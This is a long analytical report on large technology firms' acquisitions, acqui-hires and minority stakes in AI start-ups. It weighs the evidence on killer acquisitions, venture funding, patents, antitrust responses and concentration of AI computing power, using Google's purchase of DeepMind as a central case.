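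The antitrust agencies may treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, which can require a merger filing, because nobody else can then use the technology. A non-exclusive licence normally needs no filing, since the start-up can still license others, and neither does hiring people. Nvidia's licence from Groq, a designer of AI chips, was non-exclusive, according to Shannon (2026), in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*. Shannon argues that Nvidia and others designed such deals to bypass merger review and left Groq a "legally independent husk". The price of the Groq deal was more than seven times what Intel had paid for Nervana, Movidius and Habana together.

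### How regulators have responded

European authorities were the first to decide that such a deal could be a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated Microsoft's hiring from Inflection on that basis and cleared it in September 2024. Germany's competition authority also concluded that the deal counted as a merger but had no power to review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

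In 2021 Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned that technology firms might be structuring deals to avoid notifying the agencies, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). On 15 January 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said the FTC could examine such deals even when nobody had filed a notice, and warned firms against "creative deal structures", according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether acqui-hires were an attempt to get around merger review, as Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported.

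In February, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Department of Justice to investigate the recent deals and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. The FTC's top antitrust official went further than Ferguson in March, saying the deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting rules, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

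The agencies must first decide whether the firms should have filed. Under the reporting rules, officials must ignore a structure that the parties chose in order to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. The firms can reply that they had other reasons, such as moving quickly or not wanting the start-up's product, debts and remaining staff. A separate legal question, according to WilmerHale, is whether a deal damages a young competitor so badly that it has the effect of an acquisition, whatever its form. A firm could lose on that question even if it had no duty to file. But merger law covers purchases of shares and assets, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that a licence and a group of job offers amount to such a purchase.

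In the summer of 2026, companies still had reason to be unsure what separated ordinary movement of staff from harmful consolidation, and the law firm Torys (2026) advised those investing in AI to press for clear rules. By December, Hoppe (2026) was warning start-ups in *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?* that federal officials increasingly suspected large technology firms of buying small AI companies to neutralise them, including in deals below the reporting threshold.

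## What happened to the acquired products and to competition

Bottan and Gautier traced 56 AI companies that the Big Five bought between 2015 and 2021, and found that 46 of their products (82 percent) had disappeared, compared with 61 percent across all industries. They left out later purchases because they thought it too early to judge a company bought less than four years before.

| Outcome | Meaning | AI companies | All industries |
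|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | On offer under its own brand and website | 7 (13%) | 61 (19%) |
| Integrated | On offer, but through the acquirer's website | 3 (5%) | 38 (12%) |
| Not active | No longer on offer, with no announcement | 41 (73%) | 156 (48%) |
| Announced discontinued | The acquirer announced the end | 5 (9%) | 43 (13%) |
| Unknown | – | 0 | 29 (9%) |
| Total | | 56 | 327 |

The gap between AI and other fields is smaller than it looks, because the 61 percent figure is calculated as if none of the products of the 29 companies whose fate is unknown had been discontinued. Excluding those companies raises the figure to 67 percent.

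The mix of buyers also affects how many AI products disappeared. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, found that among companies whose fate they could establish, 91 percent of Apple's purchases had disappeared, against 53 percent of Microsoft's. Apple buys the most AI companies. If each firm's AI products had disappeared at that firm's usual rate, and the firms had shared the AI purchases in the proportions Corrigan and colleagues found, about 73 percent would have disappeared, or 41 of the 56. The actual number was 46, so the case that AI products fared unusually badly depends on about five companies. The calculation is rough, because the two studies cover different years and each firm's usual rate already includes its AI deals.

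### Why a vanished website proves little

Bottan and Gautier looked for a product's name and website, not its technology. They class Moodstocks, a French image-recognition company that Google bought, as inactive, but add that its staff and technology reportedly went into Google's work on virtual and augmented reality. Microsoft turned Maluuba's team into a research laboratory. Apple put PrimeSense's depth sensing into Face ID, and PrimeSense no longer sells anything under its own name.

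The opposite mistake is also possible, since a firm can keep a website running after it has stopped improving the product.

Bottan and Gautier offer two explanations for the AI figure. The acquirers may have wanted the technology more than the products, or AI companies may fail more often whether or not they are bought. Deciding between these explanations would require the same data on AI start-ups that were not acquired. Many of those must also have closed, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether being acquired made a product more or less likely to survive.

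### What a killer acquisition is

Some closures could be deliberate. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied "killer acquisitions" among drug companies, in which an established firm buys an innovative company and ends its project to prevent future competition.

A company can profit by buying a start-up and shutting down its rival product. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a drug. A start-up has a rival drug that would cost $10 million to finish and would then earn $25 million, so the start-up is worth $15 million on its own. The new drug would also cut the older company's earnings to $60 million. If the older company bought the start-up and sold both drugs, the drugs would mostly take sales from each other. The company might earn $105 million, or $95 million after the cost of finishing the new drug. It does better to stop the project and keep its $100 million. It would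 pay up to $40 million to avoid the lost earnings, so any price between $15 million and $40 million benefits both companies, but patients lose the new drug.

A buyer with no competing drug has no sales to protect, so it would finish developing a drug it acquired. Cunningham and her colleagues tested for killer acquisitions by comparing these buyers with buyers that did have a competing drug. Jin and colleagues report that the study found development was 23.4 percent less likely when the acquirer had an overlapping drug, and that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions.

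### Whether the idea fits AI start-ups

An AI purchase could be a killer acquisition only if the start-up's product threatened the acquirer's current or expected sales. How much overlap researchers find depends on how broadly they define the acquirer's business. Jin and colleagues found that only 28 of the Big Five's 595 technology purchases from 2010 to 2020 were in the category that had been the firm's core business at the start. Another 332 were in a category that the firm had already entered through an earlier purchase. In *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, a study of 60 countries, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025) found that acquired start-ups were technologically close to their acquirers and often in the same industry.

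The acquirer would also have to gain more by discontinuing the product than by using it. That seems less likely in AI than in drugs. A better speech recogniser makes a phone more attractive without taking sales from it, and a firm with hundreds of millions of users can offer the improvement widely at little extra cost.

Jin and colleagues argue that killer acquisitions should be expensive, because the acquirer must pay more than the target expects to earn alone. Most of the Big Five's unreported deals were cheap, but this is only weak evidence that they were not killer acquisitions, because a young company with no product and no other bidder may expect to earn very little.

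Finally, closing the start-up would have to keep competition away for some time. Patents protect a drug, and a rival needs years of trials to develop a replacement. But AI researchers publish many of their methods, and engineers can leave and start another company, as two of Siri's founders did with Viv. An acquirer that closed an AI start-up might therefore delay competition only briefly, unless the start-up had data or users that nobody else could obtain.

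### Looking for suspicious closures

Bottan and Gautier screened the Big Five's purchases in all industries for closures that might fit the theory. They looked at products the acquirer had announced it was discontinuing and checked whether the acquirer had a similar product and how soon after the purchase it closed the acquired one. They had enough information on 36 products. Fifteen closed in the same calendar year as the purchase, and the acquirer had an in-house alternative for six of those. Six more closed a year later, three of them with an in-house alternative. In total, nine of the 327 purchases were suspicious.

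Some or all of the nine may have innocent explanations, because a firm with two similar products has an ordinary reason to drop one. Apple bought Fleetsmith, whose software managed a company's Apple devices, in 2020. It closed the service two years later and suggested that customers move to alternatives, including its own Apple Business Essentials. The screen may also have missed cases, because it excludes every product that disappeared without an announcement. In AI, 41 of the 46 products that disappeared did so without one.

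Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas (2023), in *Killer Acquisitions*, examined European Commission merger cases in digital industries and found no factual evidence for the theory that large firms buy start-ups to shut down potential competitors. They had few cases, and the Commission did not review Google's purchase of DeepMind.

An acquisition can also hurt competitors even if the product survives. Amazon kept developing Kiva's warehouse robots but stopped selling them to other retailers, so Staples and Gap lost a supplier. Economists call this foreclosure. Researchers would miss this harm if they checked only whether the technology was abandoned, and would count Kiva as a closed product if they checked only for its brand and website.

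### What happened to the patents

*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) looks for effects on invention instead of products. Its dataset contains 1,190 start-up purchases by eight firms: the Big Five, Intel, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the chip designer Qualcomm. Only about a third of the targets had any patents, ranging from 17 percent of Facebook's purchases to 70 percent of Qualcomm's.

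Part of the study compares patenting across 1,289 of the classes that patent offices use to sort inventions. These classes are in physics and electricity, which cover most computing. In 303 of them, at least one of the eight firms had bought a start-up with a patent. Patenting in those classes was already growing by about 9 percent a year before the first purchase, while it was shrinking in the average class without such a purchase, so a simple comparison would have made the purchases seem to increase patenting. The researchers therefore paired 275 of the 303 classes with classes of similar size and growth where the firms had made no such purchase.

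After the eight firms' first purchase in a class, patenting rose faster than in the paired classes only where the firms went on to buy more start-ups. A single purchase made no significant difference, and patenting did not pick up after the last purchase in a class. Most likely, acquirers follow fields that are already growing. Ederer and colleagues caution that acquirers may know in advance which fields will grow, a problem that pairing classes by past growth cannot correct.

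The other part of the study tracks citations to individual patents. A patent lists earlier patents that it draws on, so researchers often measure a patent's influence by how many later patents cite it. The researchers compared the change in citations to acquired patents with the change for other patents in the same class. For example, if citations to an acquired patent rose from 1.3 to 2.6 a year while citations to comparable patents rose from 0.8 to 1.0, the estimated effect would be 1.3 minus 0.2, or 1.1 citations a year.

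The actual estimate was also about 1.1 extra citations a year, against an average of 0.8 for all the patents in the comparison. Acquirers citing the patents they had acquired explain only part of this gain, which was still 0.85 without their citations. When the researchers grouped patents that cover the same invention, the gain fell to 0.43, still large next to an average of 0.48 on that measure.

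It is less certain whether the purchases caused the increase. Citations were already rising in the five years before the purchase if they are dated by when the citing patent was applied for, but the rise in the last three of those years disappears if they are dated by when it was granted. Ederer and colleagues favour a causal reading because applicants and examiners can add citations while an application is pending. They accept that a sceptic could conclude that acquirers chose patents that were about to become important.

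Job histories from online résumés, available for 606 of the targets, point to a possible cause. On average, 45 percent of a target's employees were still at the acquirer three years after the deal. Patents gained fewer citations where more of the staff stayed. At companies that kept about 85 percent of their employees, the gain was about 0.3 citations a year smaller than at companies with average retention. The researchers suggest that people who leave take their knowledge to other firms, which then build on it. If so, an acquirer would have trouble suppressing a target's technology.

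Patents give only a partial view of what happened to the acquired products and to competition. Two-thirds of the targets had none, and patents do not record trained models, private data sets or a team's skill. Patent citations also do not show whether customers can still buy a product or what they pay for it. Citations might increase because rivals' lawyers have a new reason to study a patent once Google owns it.

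### New companies and venture funding

Acquisitions may also affect start-ups that nobody buys. The chance of selling to a large firm normally attracts founders and investors, but *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) argues that it can deter them around platforms such as social networks, where switching is hard and users need other users around them. If people expect Facebook to buy a new messaging app and build its features into Messenger, they have little reason to switch now. The app then gains fewer users and is worth less to both investors and Facebook. New ventures near the platform are then not worth funding, and the paper calls this area a kill zone.

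One study examined changes in venture investment after major purchases by Facebook and Google, but its sample was small, with seven software companies, according to Koski, Kässi and Braesemann in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*. Koski and colleagues studied the effects of such purchases on a much larger scale, using 742 product markets, as classified by Crunchbase, and purchases by the Big Five and IBM from 2003 to 2021. They compared markets in which one of the six firms had made a purchase with similar markets in which none had, measuring venture funding and the entry rate, meaning new companies as a share of existing ones.

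Within five years of the first purchase, entry in both the United States and the European Union had fallen by more than 20 percent relative to the comparison markets. Venture funding, measured the same way, fell by 56 percent in the EU and by more in the United States.

In the United States, the markets that the six firms chose had higher entry rates than the comparison markets before the purchase. They lost that lead afterwards, and from the fourth year there was no significant difference. In the EU, entry rates fell significantly below those of the comparison markets from the sixth year on.

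Koski and colleagues say that the fall in funding may have a cause other than a kill zone. Investors may back start-ups in the hope of selling them to a large firm, and once that firm has bought the best one, the others lose their most likely buyer. Funding falls in either case, but under this explanation the hope of a sale had attracted the money.

Jin and colleagues (2022) found no sign that acquisitions by the Big Five deter other firms from buying in the same area. Using the S&P database's narrow categories of technology business, they counted the firms that made their first purchase in each category every year. Categories where one of the Big Five had bought went on to have about six more first-time buyers on average than comparable categories, though most of the year-by-year differences were not significant. The researchers treat the result as a correlation.

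### The comparison with private equity

To judge whether the Big Five buy unusually often, the same study compares them with the 25 largest private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually sell them later. Since 2018 these firms have each bought more technology companies per year, on average, than the Big Five have. Over the whole period from 2010 to 2020, however, the Big Five bought more, averaging 119 purchases each against 79.

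The Big Five and large private equity firms buy different kinds of companies, however. The average target was 19 years old for the private equity firms and eight for the Big Five. About 27 percent of the Big Five's targets sold to consumers, compared with 3 percent for private equity. The Big Five's pace of buying is therefore not unique, but the comparison is of little help in judging their purchases of young companies that might have become rivals.

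Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) also found that venture capital activity rose by similar amounts after purchases by large technology platforms and by other large acquirers, and rose more after private equity buyouts. This is hard to reconcile with Koski and colleagues' result.

Prado and Bauer, in *Effects of Big Tech Acquisitions on Start-up Funding and Innovation* (2021), analysed more than 32,000 venture deals in 173 segments of the technology industry and found that purchases by the Big Five briefly raised venture activity. Gugler, Szücs and Wohak, in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation* (2023), found that venture investment clearly fell after the Big Five's purchases, while the effect on patenting varied with the acquirer and the period. About 10 percent of the deals reduced both venture investment and patenting. The effects improved over time, which the researchers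 connect with the five firms becoming more alike and competing harder with one another.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What counts as a market | What the researchers measured | After a large firm's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (2022) | S&P business categories | Firms buying there for the first time | No slowdown |
| Koski and colleagues | 742 Crunchbase categories | New companies and venture funding | Both fell relative to similar markets |
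| Prado and Bauer | 173 industry segments | Venture activity | A short-lived rise |
| Ederer and colleagues | Patent classes | Patent applications | A rise only where more purchases followed |

Some of the findings only seem to conflict, because the researchers measured different things. A purchase by Google could draw other large buyers into a category while leading founders to go elsewhere. Jin and colleagues would then find no slowdown, while Koski and colleagues would find one. Timing could reconcile other results. Prado and Bauer found a rise in venture activity that faded within a few quarters, while Koski and colleagues followed markets for five to ten years. A brief rise followed by a long decline would fit both.

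The choice of comparison group is a more serious problem. Large firms buy in fields that are doing well, and a field that is doing unusually well tends to slow down whether or not anyone buys a company in it. Koski and colleagues matched markets by industry group and by growth in the year before the first purchase, but this cannot identify a field that is about to peak. They doubt that ageing technology explains their result, because their data cover many industries over 20 years. But if large firms usually buy near the peak, they would do so in every industry, and covering more industries would not solve the problem. Ederer and colleagues' patent data show growth before the first purchase and none afterwards unless more purchases follow, which looks like this pattern.

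Market definitions also differ. Crunchbase can give one company several tags, so a single purchase can count as entry into several markets, including some in which the start-up hardly competed. Patent classes group similar inventions, which may end up in unrelated products. Neither tags nor patent classes define a market as a competition authority would, by which products customers could switch between.

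### How much of this applies to AI

Of these results, only the count of 56 products is limited to AI companies. The studies of patents, entry and funding cover technology in general. Crunchbase's tags for artificial intelligence and machine learning would make up at most two of Koski and colleagues' 742 markets, so the average across markets could fall while the figure for AI rose.

Founders started 75 percent more American AI companies in 2017 than in 2014, by Corrigan and colleagues' count, while purchases of AI companies more than tripled. Any "kill zone" that deterred founders was therefore too weak to shrink the field as a whole. The rise doesn't show that the purchases encouraged entry, since even more founders might have entered without them. Entry could also have fallen in a narrow speciality such as voice assistants while the total grew.

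The kill zone theory also fits some AI start-ups better than others. It applies when customers hesitate to adopt a product because they expect a platform to absorb it. Ozlo, whose assistant Facebook bought for Messenger, might have faced such customers. DeepMind had no customers, and its investors had no sales revenue while they waited, so the prospect of a buyer probably made the company easier to fund.

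The patent results are the hardest to apply to AI start-ups, because an AI laboratory's main output may be published papers, trained models and people who know how to build the next model. When DeepMind's researchers published the methods behind AlphaGo, other laboratories could build on them without citing a patent, and a study of patent citations would not have counted that work.

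## Whether the acquisitions concentrated AI capability

AI capability is the ability to build and run leading AI systems. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers use leading models, computing power, published research and the number of AI researchers as proxies. Large firms' share varies widely from one proxy to another.

### What the large firms hold

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of "notable" AI models, which its staff choose for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being widely cited. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the list, companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities working alone made one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12, the Chinese firm Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, together about half of the total.

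Google used to be much further ahead in AI. From 2014 to 2025 it made 191 of roughly 800 notable models (24 percent), followed by Meta with 86, OpenAI with 59 and Microsoft with 42. In 2025 its share was only 13 percent, but this understates Google's position because a count gives a minor model the same weight as a very strong one. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

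Development of notable AI models in 2025 was far more concentrated than purchases of AI companies between 2010 and August 2019. The Herfindahl index was about 900 for the models and 41 to 44 for the purchases. The model figure is approximate because several organisations can share the credit for one model.

Ownership of computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022.

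The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor, that would do the same work.

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
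| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from cloud firms |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Owned by Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from cloud firms |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly owned by Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

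The ranges overlap so much that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have had the most computing power. The five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest goes to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media.

Judging by published research, AI capability does not appear to be concentrated in companies, but companies may be publishing less of what they know. Stanford HAI found that universities produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5 percent. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

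Researchers are the hardest to measure. The AI Index counts them by country, not by employer. It lists 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which ranks second in data that exclude China. The estimate that ten very large companies had 10 percent of AI talent dates from the 2010s.

### DeepMind's role at Google

Google's purchase of DeepMind is the best evidence that an acquisition added to a large firm's AI capability. For nine years Google ran DeepMind alongside Google Brain, a research group it had started itself. It merged the two into Google DeepMind in April 2023, and the combined group builds the Gemini models.

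DeepMind's people did well out of the merger. Hassabis ran the combined group from London, and in recent years it has taken control of Alphabet's other AI work. *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column reprinted in ThePrint, describes DeepMind as a US takeover externally that became a British one internally.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became Alphabet's chief scientist (eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*, 2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in California but had joined DeepMind before Google bought it, so a researcher from the acquired company still leads Google's main AI group twelve years after the sale.

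It is hard to say how much of Gemini's strength comes from Google's purchase of DeepMind. Gemini is built on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google's own researchers published in 2017 and that all the other leading language models use. The AI Index counts DeepMind's models as Google's, so its total of 191 models can't be divided between the two. Google Brain had also gained from Google's acquisition of Geoffrey Hinton's company.

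### Many purchases and few leading models

If buying start-ups were the main way to gain capability, the firms that bought the most should make the largest number of leading models. The table compares Corrigan and colleagues' count of purchases with the AI Index's count of notable models.

| Firm | AI companies bought, 2014 to 2023 | Notable models, 2014 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 30 | 10 or fewer |
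| Microsoft | 21 | 42 |
| Alphabet | 18 | 191 |
| Intel | 17 | 10 or fewer |
| IBM | 14 | 10 or fewer |
| Meta | 14 | 86 |
| Amazon | 6 | 10 or fewer |
| OpenAI | Under 10 | 59 |
| Anthropic | Under 10 | 13 |

Apple bought the most companies but is not among the 20 organisations with the most notable models, for 2025 or for the whole period. Meta bought fewer than half as many companies but made at least eight times as many notable models. The investor Keith Rabois, whom Blankertz and colleagues quote, said in July 2025 that Apple had missed "the AI wave" but was still worth trillions of dollars because it controls so much of its own product, from hardware to software.

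Apple bought dozens of AI companies without becoming a leading developer. That doesn't mean the purchases failed, because most of the companies worked on speech, cameras or tools for Apple's own devices, and a better camera would not put Apple on a list of notable models.

OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can also reach the frontier of AI without being bought or buying much. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Google's acquisitions helped OpenAI a little, since Ilya Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, which had hired him when it bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up.

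### How the start-ups would have fared alone

Whether an acquisition concentrated capability depends on what would have happened without it. DeepMind might have become a third independent laboratory alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, run out of money, or been bought by Facebook instead. Corrigan and colleagues write that nobody can know what would have happened, though they find it hard to imagine that Alphabet would have been better off without DeepMind.

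The column in ThePrint concedes that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to keep its research culture going for so long. But OpenAI later raised billions of dollars for research that was also far from profitable, so a lack of revenue would not necessarily have ended DeepMind's research. In 2014, however, investors were much less used to such sums.

If Google and an independent DeepMind had each made 6 of the 12 notable models that Google made in 2025, the Herfindahl index would have been about 820 instead of 900. If Facebook had bought DeepMind and gained those 6 models, the index would have been about 860. By this rough estimate, even the most famous acquisition of the decade changed the index by less than a tenth. The calculation leaves out model quality, and a third strong independent laboratory might have mattered more to customers than the index suggests.

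The acquisitions' effect is also hard to isolate, because the large firms already had money, data and computing power, which would have helped them build strong models anyway. Comparing firms that bought start-ups with firms that did not would partly measure wealth. A fairer test would compare start-ups that a large firm bought with similar ones that it nearly bought, but most failed talks stay secret.

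The Big Five's purchases of AI companies fell by half between the mid-2010s and the years after 2021, yet the largest owners' share of computing power rose from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years. New acquisitions therefore can't explain much of that rise. Older ones could still have contributed, because a purchase may take years to produce results, as DeepMind's did.

### Building, hiring and computing power

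About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, chips it designed itself, while the other large cloud firms rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in computing power to TPUs. Amazon's AI chips, by contrast, trace back to its acquisition of Annapurna Labs.

The industry spends far more on chips and data centres than on buying start-ups. Epoch AI expects this spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The highest reported price for DeepMind, $650 million, is less than a thousandth of that. A firm with the right researchers but without this kind of money could not train the largest models. The same constraint helps explain why universities, once a major source of notable models, now produce so few.

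Technology firms also hired directly from universities. In December 2013, weeks before Google agreed to buy DeepMind, Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer at New York University, to set up its AI laboratory. LeCun kept his university post. The laboratory recruited researchers individually and produced many of Meta's 86 notable models. Facebook had failed to acquire DeepMind but still ranked second to Google in notable models, which is good evidence that direct hiring could work as well as an acquisition.

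Hiring does not guarantee a lasting lead. Meta made only 3 notable models in 2025, the same year as its deal with Scale AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also offered leading researchers very large pay packages that year, according to Epoch AI.

### From purchases to minority stakes

Large firms now invest in far more companies than they buy. Google made 34 purchases and 20 investments in 2010. It bought 39 companies in 2014 and 3 in 2024, according to Blankertz and colleagues, who used PitchBook data. Investments peaked at 743 in 2022 and have stayed above 600 a year since.

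| Firm | Investments recorded through 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google | 5,899 |
| Microsoft | 2,246 |
| Amazon | 1,096 |
| Meta | 267 |
| Apple | 48 |

The researchers offer several possible reasons for the shift. Investing may be easier than buying, firms may have feared the competition authorities, and more start-ups were looking for money. They argue that the investments give Google influence over thousands of companies that regulators never examine.

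The figures overstate how much control Google has gained. They cover every industry, not only AI, and "investment" includes grants and non-cash support. The Google for Startups programme accounts for 57.8 percent of Google's total from 2015 to 2024, and many of the companies in it give up no shares. A start-up that receives free cloud computing may come to depend on Google's service, but this gives Google no right to appoint its directors.

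The stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are different because of their size. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to give OpenAI $10 billion in cash and cloud credits for an exclusive licence to its models and a large share of its profits. Corrigan and colleagues say this gave Microsoft many of the benefits of buying OpenAI without a government merger review. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27 percent. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights. Both developers have raised more money since, so these percentages have probably changed.

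The investors also supply computing power to the developers. Much of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 was in an Amazon data-centre complex in Indiana, which held Amazon chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Part of an investment can therefore return to the investor as payment for computing power. A cloud firm that owns a stake in a developer gains if the developer makes a profit, but also if it only uses a lot of computing power.

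Even so, the developers have been able to rent computing capacity from more than one company. OpenAI agreed to rent from Google in 2025 and from Amazon in February 2026. In April Anthropic signed large expansions of its agreements with both Amazon and Google, and it has since agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. These deals make it less likely that any single investor could dictate terms.

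If OpenAI and Anthropic continue to grow faster than the rest of the industry, AI capability may become concentrated in companies that no large firm bought. Epoch AI estimates their combined share of working AI chips at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a 20 percent share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI doesn't expect growth to stay that fast, because chip production could not keep up without a much larger economy.

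### Entrenchment or a diffuse market

Critics of the large firms see purchases and stakes as parts of one strategy. Blankertz and colleagues object that competition authorities look mainly for mergers between direct rivals and pay too little attention to firms that buy suppliers, customers or other companies in the same supply chain. Google owns chips, data centres, models and products that reach users, so a small purchase at any stage can strengthen the others. The main examples Blankertz and colleagues give are not AI companies. Regulators approved Google's purchase of the advertising-technology company DoubleClick in 2007 and 2008 after concluding that Google was unlikely to use it to shut out competitors. US courts have since found that Google illegally monopolised parts of the advertising-technology market.

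The main evidence that the market was diffuse is the large number of buyers, 1,446 in Corrigan and colleagues' data. Corrigan and colleagues found no sign that large firms were trying to "roll up" the AI industry, as buyers have done with defence suppliers, and the number of AI companies kept growing during the acquisitions. But they warn that some of the most frequent buyers also run the computing services that other developers depend on.

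Both arguments can be right, because acquisitions were spread across many firms while computing power and the leading models are concentrated in a few. But this concentration is weak evidence that the acquisitions caused it, especially since two of the three leading developers grew outside the large firms. Critics have a stronger case about dependence, since both of those developers rely mostly on rented chips.

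### Buying abroad and the sale of DeepMind

American companies bought 1,690 AI companies between 2014 and 2023, of which 503, or 30 percent, were foreign, according to Corrigan and colleagues. The foreign companies came from more than 50 countries, but over half were in Britain, Canada, Israel or India, with British and Canadian companies the most common. Foreign buyers bought 272 American AI companies in the same period. Chinese companies made only six of those purchases, the last in 2021.

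The balance therefore favoured the United States by nearly two to one. The count leaves out sales with no American party, so it can't show what share of British or Canadian start-ups went to American buyers. An acquisition also doesn't always move the work to the buyer's country. DeepMind's researchers, for example, stayed in London after Google bought the company.

Corrigan and colleagues write that the British government has noted that DeepMind's sale may have set back the country's own AI industry. They cite only the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a general law that lets ministers review and block takeovers on security grounds. The law is evidence that the government wanted more control over such sales, but not that it had reached this conclusion about DeepMind.

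Politicians paid little attention to DeepMind's sale to Google at the time. DeepMind came up in a House of Lords debate on research spending in July 2014, months after the sale, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024). Four years later the British investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it could still buy DeepMind out of Google. In 2023 the government appointed Hogarth to chair its new AI safety taskforce.

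Britain has since settled for cooperation with Google. The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the government's AI Security Institute priority access to the company's most advanced models. The agreement lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. In July 2026 the government abolished the department that made the agreement, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026).

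The 2026 reshuffle revived the argument about what Britain lost. According to the column in ThePrint, if DeepMind accounts for 1 percent of Alphabet's present value, it would be worth about $44 billion and rank among the top quarter of FTSE 100 companies. The 1 percent is an assumption, and part of any such value comes from Google's money and chips. The column's argument about jobs is stronger, because senior posts tend to attract other skilled work and related businesses, and the top post has now moved to California.

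British ministers have become more willing to intervene. The trade secretary, Peter Kyle, said in 2026 that the state would "aggressively" take larger stakes in fast-growing companies to keep them in the country, according to AJ Bell's *State to take 'aggressive' stakes in UK firms; offer AI bootcamps*. Opponents of blocking sales argue that many founders start companies hoping to sell them, and may go elsewhere if the government can block a sale. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Should we stop selling the crown jewels of tech?* said that nobody had forced DeepMind to sell.
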